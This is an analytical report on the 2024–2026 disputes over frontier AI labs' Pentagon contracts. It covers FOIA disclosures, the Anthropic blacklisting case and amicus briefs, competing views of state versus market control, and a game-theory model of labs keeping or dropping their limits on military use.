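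### How The Intercept obtained the contracts

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. It does not apply to companies, so a reporter who wants a lab's contract has to request the Pentagon's copy. The agency may remove classified material and confidential business information, among other things. If it refuses or delays too long, the requester can sue, and a judge can order it to release records that aren't exempt.

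The Intercept needed such a lawsuit and a legal nonprofit's help to get its 400 pages on the four prototype agreements. It published them in September 2026, about fourteen months after the labs had signed. By then OpenAI, Google and xAI had moved on to classified work, and Anthropic had been through seven months of public conflict over terms that almost no outsiders could read. The law gives the public a right to see contracts, but too slowly to inform a negotiation that lasts a few weeks.

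The suit has not led to any known change in a contract. It led OpenAI and the Pentagon to publicly deny that they had agreed to "minimal refusal rates", which would make it awkward for either to agree to such a term later. The signed version of that document is still unpublished, as are the classified-network contracts of Google and xAI, the descriptions of what the labs must deliver, and the text on how OpenAI oversees its system. Vivian Dong, of the nonprofit that helped with the suit, said the public deserved to know "under what constraints" the Pentagon uses the technology.

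OpenAI voluntarily published the wording of its surveillance clause, which let lawyers point out a gap in it, and the company amended the clause within days. Readers could also check the company's claims. An OpenAI official named Mulligan wrote that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercially available data at scale. The Intercept (2026) showed that this was wrong, at least in the government's own view, by citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report that described agencies, including the Pentagon, collecting such data. Google's contract for classified work is secret, so outsiders cannot check it in the same way.

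### Who should decide, and what they need to see

Altman told employees that OpenAI does not "get to make operational decisions" about how the military uses its technology, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. This fits the Pentagon's argument that elected officials, not companies, should decide military uses. The argument applies equally to employees, since a few hundred engineers in San Francisco represent the country no better than their bosses do. Many people who would have welcomed the petitions' success might have objected if the same employees had vetoed a military use those people supported.

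But Congress is elected too, and by Warren's account the Pentagon had not shown it the terms. Warren argued that the exact wording is "critical" to judging what the agreements mean for security and civil rights. Her point is strong because "any lawful use" leaves the limits to the law, and legislators cannot easily fix gaps in the law if they do not know which uses the contracts permit. Voters likewise cannot hold an official responsible for accepting a weak surveillance clause they have never seen.

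The Pentagon has legitimate secrets in these contracts. An adversary could learn from a list of deliverables which missions the military wants to automate. A clause that forbids spying on Americans reveals much less, and OpenAI has already published one without obvious harm. The department could publish the limits on use and show the rest to the armed services committees in closed session.

Democrats won the House in November and are due to take control on 3 January 2027. Their committee chairs will then be able to subpoena the contracts that Warren could only request.

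## The cases compared: who sets the goals, the pace and the limits

The public record has large gaps, but it is good enough to compare the cases on the five tests. The table lists whoever made the final decision in each case and leaves out labs and agencies that only gave advice.

| Case | Who pays | Who sets the goals | Who sets the pace | Who sets the limits on use | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
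| Meta's Llama, 2024 | Meta builds it; contractors adapt it | Meta | Meta | Law and government policy | No known threat |
| Claude through Palantir, 2024 | Government customers, through Palantir | Anthropic, with users' requests for Claude Gov | Anthropic | Anthropic | The sale |
| OpenAI with Anduril, 2024 | Unpublished | The two companies | The two companies | OpenAI, on paper | The sale |
| Prototype agreements, 2025 | Mostly investors; the Pentagon obligated about $8 million | Labs for models, the Pentagon for applications | The labs | Mostly the labs | The sale |
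| January 2026 strategy | Mostly investors | The Pentagon, for applications | The Pentagon, for deployment | The law, under "any lawful use" | The sale |
| Anthropic's refusal, 2026 | Government sales under 1% of revenue | Anthropic | Anthropic | Disputed | Exclusion from military work; a court blocked the wider boycott |
| OpenAI's classified contract, 2026 | Unpublished | OpenAI, though the Pentagon sought fewer refusals | OpenAI for models | Mostly the law, plus filters OpenAI says it controls | Possibly Anthropic's treatment |
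| Google's and xAI's classified work, 2026 | Unpublished | The labs | The labs for models | The Pentagon, within the law | The same, with SpaceX's other contracts also at stake for xAI |
| Release controls, June 2026 | No payment | The labs | The government, which delayed two releases | The government, for early users | A model off the market |

### Why limits moved and goals did not

Control over the limits on use changed the most. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own rules for military customers. By May 2026, all eight suppliers for the classified networks had accepted lawful use as the basic standard. But the labs were still deciding what their next models should be good at.

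Cost probably explains most of this. Officials can take control of the limits by changing a sentence in a contract. To set a frontier model's goals, they would have to pay for much of its training, or at least ask for something that banks and programmers don't already want. They mostly get what they need without doing either, because models that get better at reading contracts usually get better at reading field reports too.

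Having several suppliers also helped the Pentagon. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) points out that when the military uses several companies' models at once, each company has less power to enforce its own policy. If a lab insists on a limit, the military may give the work to a competitor. The Pentagon has a harder time getting a lab to change its main model, because the lab's other customers may pay it a hundred times more than the government does.

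The Pentagon seems to have cared more about who decides how the military uses AI than about any particular use. According to R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, it had said publicly that it did not intend to breach either of Anthropic's two limits. A concern with who decides would explain why the Pentagon tolerated Google's withdrawal from the drone contest, since withdrawing gave Google no say over what the military did next.

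The government changed the labs' pace only in June, and it did so without spending anything. A ruling by Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California helps explain how. Courts give the government more freedom to act against a critic when it acts as an employer or a buyer, for example by ending a contract. Lin refused it that extra freedom in Anthropic's case because the February orders were an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power". Until those orders, the government had dealt with the labs almost entirely as a customer. Once it began using its other powers, the labs had more to lose by refusing its demands.

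The goals could still change if funding grows sharply. Fudan University cites a request to raise the budget of the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Working Group from $225 million to $55 billion for fiscal 2027. Much of that would presumably buy drones and other hardware, but a program of that size could easily pay a lab to train a model for weapons.

### What the court briefs agree on

Anthropic lost at the D.C. Circuit, although outsiders filed fifteen briefs supporting it and only one supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, retired officers, civil liberties groups, investors and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor. The brief for the government came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI).

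The two sides agree on more than this count suggests. Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group that backed Anthropic, accepted that the government may decline to contract with a company that cannot meet its terms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), also on Anthropic's side, accepts that Congress gave the Pentagon "substantial power" over supply chain risks. The two sides disagree about what else the government may do to a company it no longer wants to buy from. A larger disagreement about who is in charge of the AI race underlies this one, and people hold at least four views on it.

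### The state as director

*The battle for AI sovereignty*, published by the European free-market foundation ECAEF, concludes from the dispute that labs may raise money and compete for customers, but the government sets the terms once it needs their technology. Several American critics of the designation hold a similar view.

Burke Kappler of CCIA, the computer industry association, makes the best legal case that the race is state-directed. He warns that the appeals ruling turned a law against foreign spying into a "potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". The court's majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". By those definitions, a lab manipulates its product when it trains a model to refuse a request, and denies its use when it declines to remove the refusal. Every frontier lab trains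 its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could threaten any lab with exclusion.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that the designation would work "less like a procurement decision and more like a commercial blacklist". It noted that Hegseth's order could reach Amazon, which had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic. "Commercial blacklist" is a fair description of the February order to cut all commercial ties, but it fits the surviving exclusion less well because the exclusion covers only military work.

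Cato Institute's *Anthropic v. Department of War* extends the argument from limits to development, claiming that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to change its algorithm to produce the results it wanted. If that were right, the case would come much closer to meeting the test of goals. But the demand of 24 February was about contract terms, and Anthropic's two limits on military use were purely contractual. Cato's claim could become more accurate in future, because the appeals judges relied heavily on how Anthropic trains Claude.

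The main difficulty for this view is that the government has asked the labs to build very little. It has not ordered or paid any lab to train a stronger model. Even its power to set limits has been incomplete. *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), published by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution days after the designation, called the designation a pressure tactic to make the labs comply, and predicted that Anthropic would settle and allow "all lawful purposes". Nine months later Anthropic had not done so, and some agencies had asked for its newest model in the meantime. The June delays are better evidence of state direction, but in that case the government was slowing the labs down rather than making them race.

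### A small customer of a commercial race

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation presents the American AI race as private. It cites figures that put US investment in AI at $109.1 billion in 2024, nearly 12 times China's. The $8 million that the Pentagon obligated to the four labs at signing is about 0.007 percent of the US figure. The foundation describes Anthropic and its competitors as an American answer to China's "top-down centralized approach" and says that many military technologies, including semiconductors, began in commercial industries.

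That history is slightly oversimplified, since the government bought nearly all the integrated circuits American companies sold in 1962. The point about today's labs is much stronger. Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* reports that Lockheed earns 92.5 percent of its revenue from government contracts, whereas Anthropic earns under 1 percent. Lockheed took about 50 years to reach that share, and Dubach expects AI labs to become defense contractors faster. But so far, Anthropic's commercial sales have grown much faster than its known military contracts.

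This view explains the deals of 2024 and 2025 well. It also explains why OpenAI's newest models reached GenAI.mil late, since the market sets the labs' release schedule and the Pentagon then tries to catch up. But it doesn't explain how the government could tell a company's other customers to leave, or take its best products off the market for 19 days, which an ordinary customer who spends so little cannot do.

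The state may have a great deal of power over the market even though it is a very small part of it. In its brief, the foundation argued that the government's actions would "likely cripple" Anthropic's ability to do business, and that losing federal agencies as customers would deny the company "necessary scale". The second claim looks wrong, because so little of Anthropic's revenue comes from them. The first was plausible in February only because Hegseth had targeted the company's private customers.

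### Companies selling urgency about China

A third view is that the labs are steering the state. Meta, OpenAI and Google all cited competition with China or other rivals when they moved closer to the military. The labs also advise the Pentagon on future risks under the 2025 agreements, and three of them helped edit the rules for reviewing their own models. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist, has accused the labs of forecasting the risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race.

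One of the government's supporters offers some evidence for this. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) complained that a company cannot "market itself as indispensable to the future" and then decide when the country may use its technology. O'Neill was criticizing Anthropic, but also assumed that officials had believed its marketing.

Anthropic's supporters made the same argument about China to the judges. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) warned that treating an American company as a foreign adversary would "further embolden China's efforts to export its own government-backed AI technology". Industry groups therefore use competition with China to argue both for selling to the military and against punishing a company that sets conditions. Officials should not give much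 weight to an argument that supports whatever its user already wants, though it may still persuade some of them.

The labs have got less out of the state than would be expected if they were steering it. The sums the Pentagon has committed are tiny, and the labs gave larger discounts in return and lost much of their control over limits. Officials also had their own reasons to want military AI. The Pentagon was already using AI on drone video in 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

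Takshashila makes a more convincing version of the argument, which is that the Pentagon used the labs' own warnings about the dangers of AI against them. If a technology might decide a war, a government will naturally ask why a private company should be able to withhold it. Mythos partly fits this pattern, since Anthropic's account of the model's hacking skill helped prompt the review system that now affects Anthropic's own releases. But the danger appears to have been real, and a lab that hid it would have behaved much worse. The labs have much more influence over what worries the government than over how it responds.

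### Elected officials in command of military use

AFPI's lawyers argue that the state should control how the military uses AI, and that private companies can still develop it. Thayer wants the people most accountable to the public to set the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations". O'Neill adds that operational control cannot rest with "a private permission structure". Judge Katsas made the argument on practical grounds, taking seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

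Of the four views, this one best describes the contracts that OpenAI, Google and xAI signed for classified work. Those contracts leave model development to the labs and most limits on military use to the law. This view also has the most persuasive argument from principle, which is that the labs are unelected.

The principle depends on the law being adequate. In their brief for Anthropic, two civil liberties groups argued that it is not (ACLU and CDT, 2026). They described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect, and how AI tools applied to it can invade privacy, discourage free speech and support discriminatory profiling. If they are right, replacing company rules, which nobody voted for, with "lawful use" would leave some uses of AI without any limit.

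Accountability also requires records. Fudan University quotes Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, as saying that American forces used Palantir's Maven system to strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. To learn who was responsible for a mistaken strike, investigators would need to know whether a model had ranked the target, how old its data were and how long a human had spent checking. Fudan discusses an explosion on 28 February that killed at least 165 people at a school in Minab, near an Iranian military site. An American official said anonymously that the United States was very likely responsible. Fudan does not claim that AI played a part, and independent investigators had not been able to work on the ground. Voters can judge officials for such an event only if the records exist and someone outside the chain of command can see them.

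The Pentagon also can't easily control how a model is used without influencing how it is developed. Anthropic teaches Claude a written "constitution" whose principles include privacy and political freedom as well as helpfulness. If the Pentagon can exclude a lab because of how its model behaves, a lab that wants the business has to train a model that behaves differently. Separate military versions have so far kept this pressure from affecting the models everyone else uses, but a lab might change its main model to avoid the expense of a second version.

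This view also doesn't explain everything the government did. The ban on Claude at civilian agencies had little to do with war, and the June delays affected ordinary customers. An official who only wanted command of military operations could have stopped buying Claude and left the rest of Anthropic's business alone.

### Two labs and one buyer

A simple example shows how one lab's refusal to drop its limits on military use can spread to another lab, or fail to. Labs A and B each decide whether to keep their limits. If both keep them, the buyer has no other supplier and accepts the limits. If only one keeps them, the buyer turns to the other and imposes a penalty, *p*, on the lab that refused. The numbers are invented and measure everything a lab cares about, including money and reputation.

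| | B keeps its limits | B drops its limits |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its limits | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0 − *p*, B gets 4 |
| A drops its limits | A gets 4, B gets 0 − *p* | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both labs do best if both keep their limits, but A has to choose without knowing what B will do. Let *q* be the chance that B keeps its limits. If A keeps its own, its expected payoff is 5*q* − *p*(1 − *q*). If A drops them, its expected payoff is 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Keeping its limits is better for A only when *q* is greater than (2 + *p*)/(3 + *p*).

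With no penalty, lab A has to be more than 67 percent sure that lab B will keep its limits before A keeps its own, and a penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 83 percent. The buyer may never have to impose the penalty, because the threat makes each lab less willing to rely on the other. Once both labs have dropped their limits, neither gains by restoring them alone.

More labs make it even harder. Suppose A has three rivals and the buyer needs only one of them to give in. With a penalty of 3, A would have to be about 94 percent sure that each rival would hold out, assuming they decide independently.

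In February 2026 Anthropic had little reason for such confidence. Hegseth had told the company that other suppliers did not share its concerns, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees urged their leaders to keep the same two limits, according to Fortune (2026). But employees do not decide which contracts their companies sign, and relations between the labs were poor. In a message to staff on 27 February, reported by The Information, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's new deal as "safety theater".

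On the example's numbers, Anthropic should therefore have given in. It may have refused because it valued the limits for their own sake. It told the California court that dropping them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Suppose keeping its limits is worth an extra 6 points to a lab, whatever happens. With a penalty of 3, the lab would get 3 points by refusing alone and 2 by giving in along with its rival, so it would refuse even if it were certain that its rival would give in.

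OpenAI's decision is harder to fit into the example. Anthropic had publicly refused the day before, so OpenAI did not have to guess what Anthropic would do. In the example, OpenAI should then have kept its own limits, for a payoff of 5 instead of 4. Instead, it accepted "all lawful purposes", with limits that mostly follow existing law.

OpenAI may have cared less about the limits than Anthropic did. But the example also assumes that the buyer gives way when every lab refuses, which was doubtful in February. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have been a natural response to a joint refusal. He could also turn to xAI or to open models. If the buyer might reject the limits and penalize both labs, OpenAI would need to be more than 80 percent sure that the buyer would accept them when the penalty is zero, and more than 87.5 percent sure when it is 3, and few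 people would have been that confident that week.

Labs also had options besides keeping or dropping their limits. OpenAI won tighter wording on surveillance after accepting the principle of lawful use, so a lab can sometimes recover part of a limit it has given up. A lab could also stop selling to the military. TechNet warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government business was worth the risk. But the government penalized Anthropic even though Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

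The courts can change the penalty for refusing, but they cannot make a rival refuse too. Even if the rehearing that Anthropic has requested cut the penalty from 3 to zero, each lab in the example would still need to be 67 percent sure that the other would refuse before refusing itself. A law that set the same limits for every supplier would remove the problem, because no lab could win business by dropping them.

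### What Chinese companies can refuse

China's military buys AI partly through published tenders, in which private companies compete with universities and state-owned arms makers. It can also adapt models that anyone can download, as its researchers did with Llama. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation contrasts the American market with China's "massive state-led investments" and its policy of military-civil fusion, which moves civilian technology into the armed forces. The two countries differ more in what a supplier can do if it objects than in how they buy. Anthropic published its refusal, sued the US government and won one of its two cases. A Chinese company can probably avoid some military work by not bidding for it. But a 2017 law requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and the courts answer to the Communist Party, so a company that openly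 banned certain military uses of its model would have little hope of defending the ban. No Chinese lab is known to have tried. One that wanted to refuse would probably have to do so quietly, and outsiders might never hear about it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* finds that both governments are increasing their oversight of AI, and that whether either takes total control will depend on how it sees the risks and on sudden leaps in the technology.
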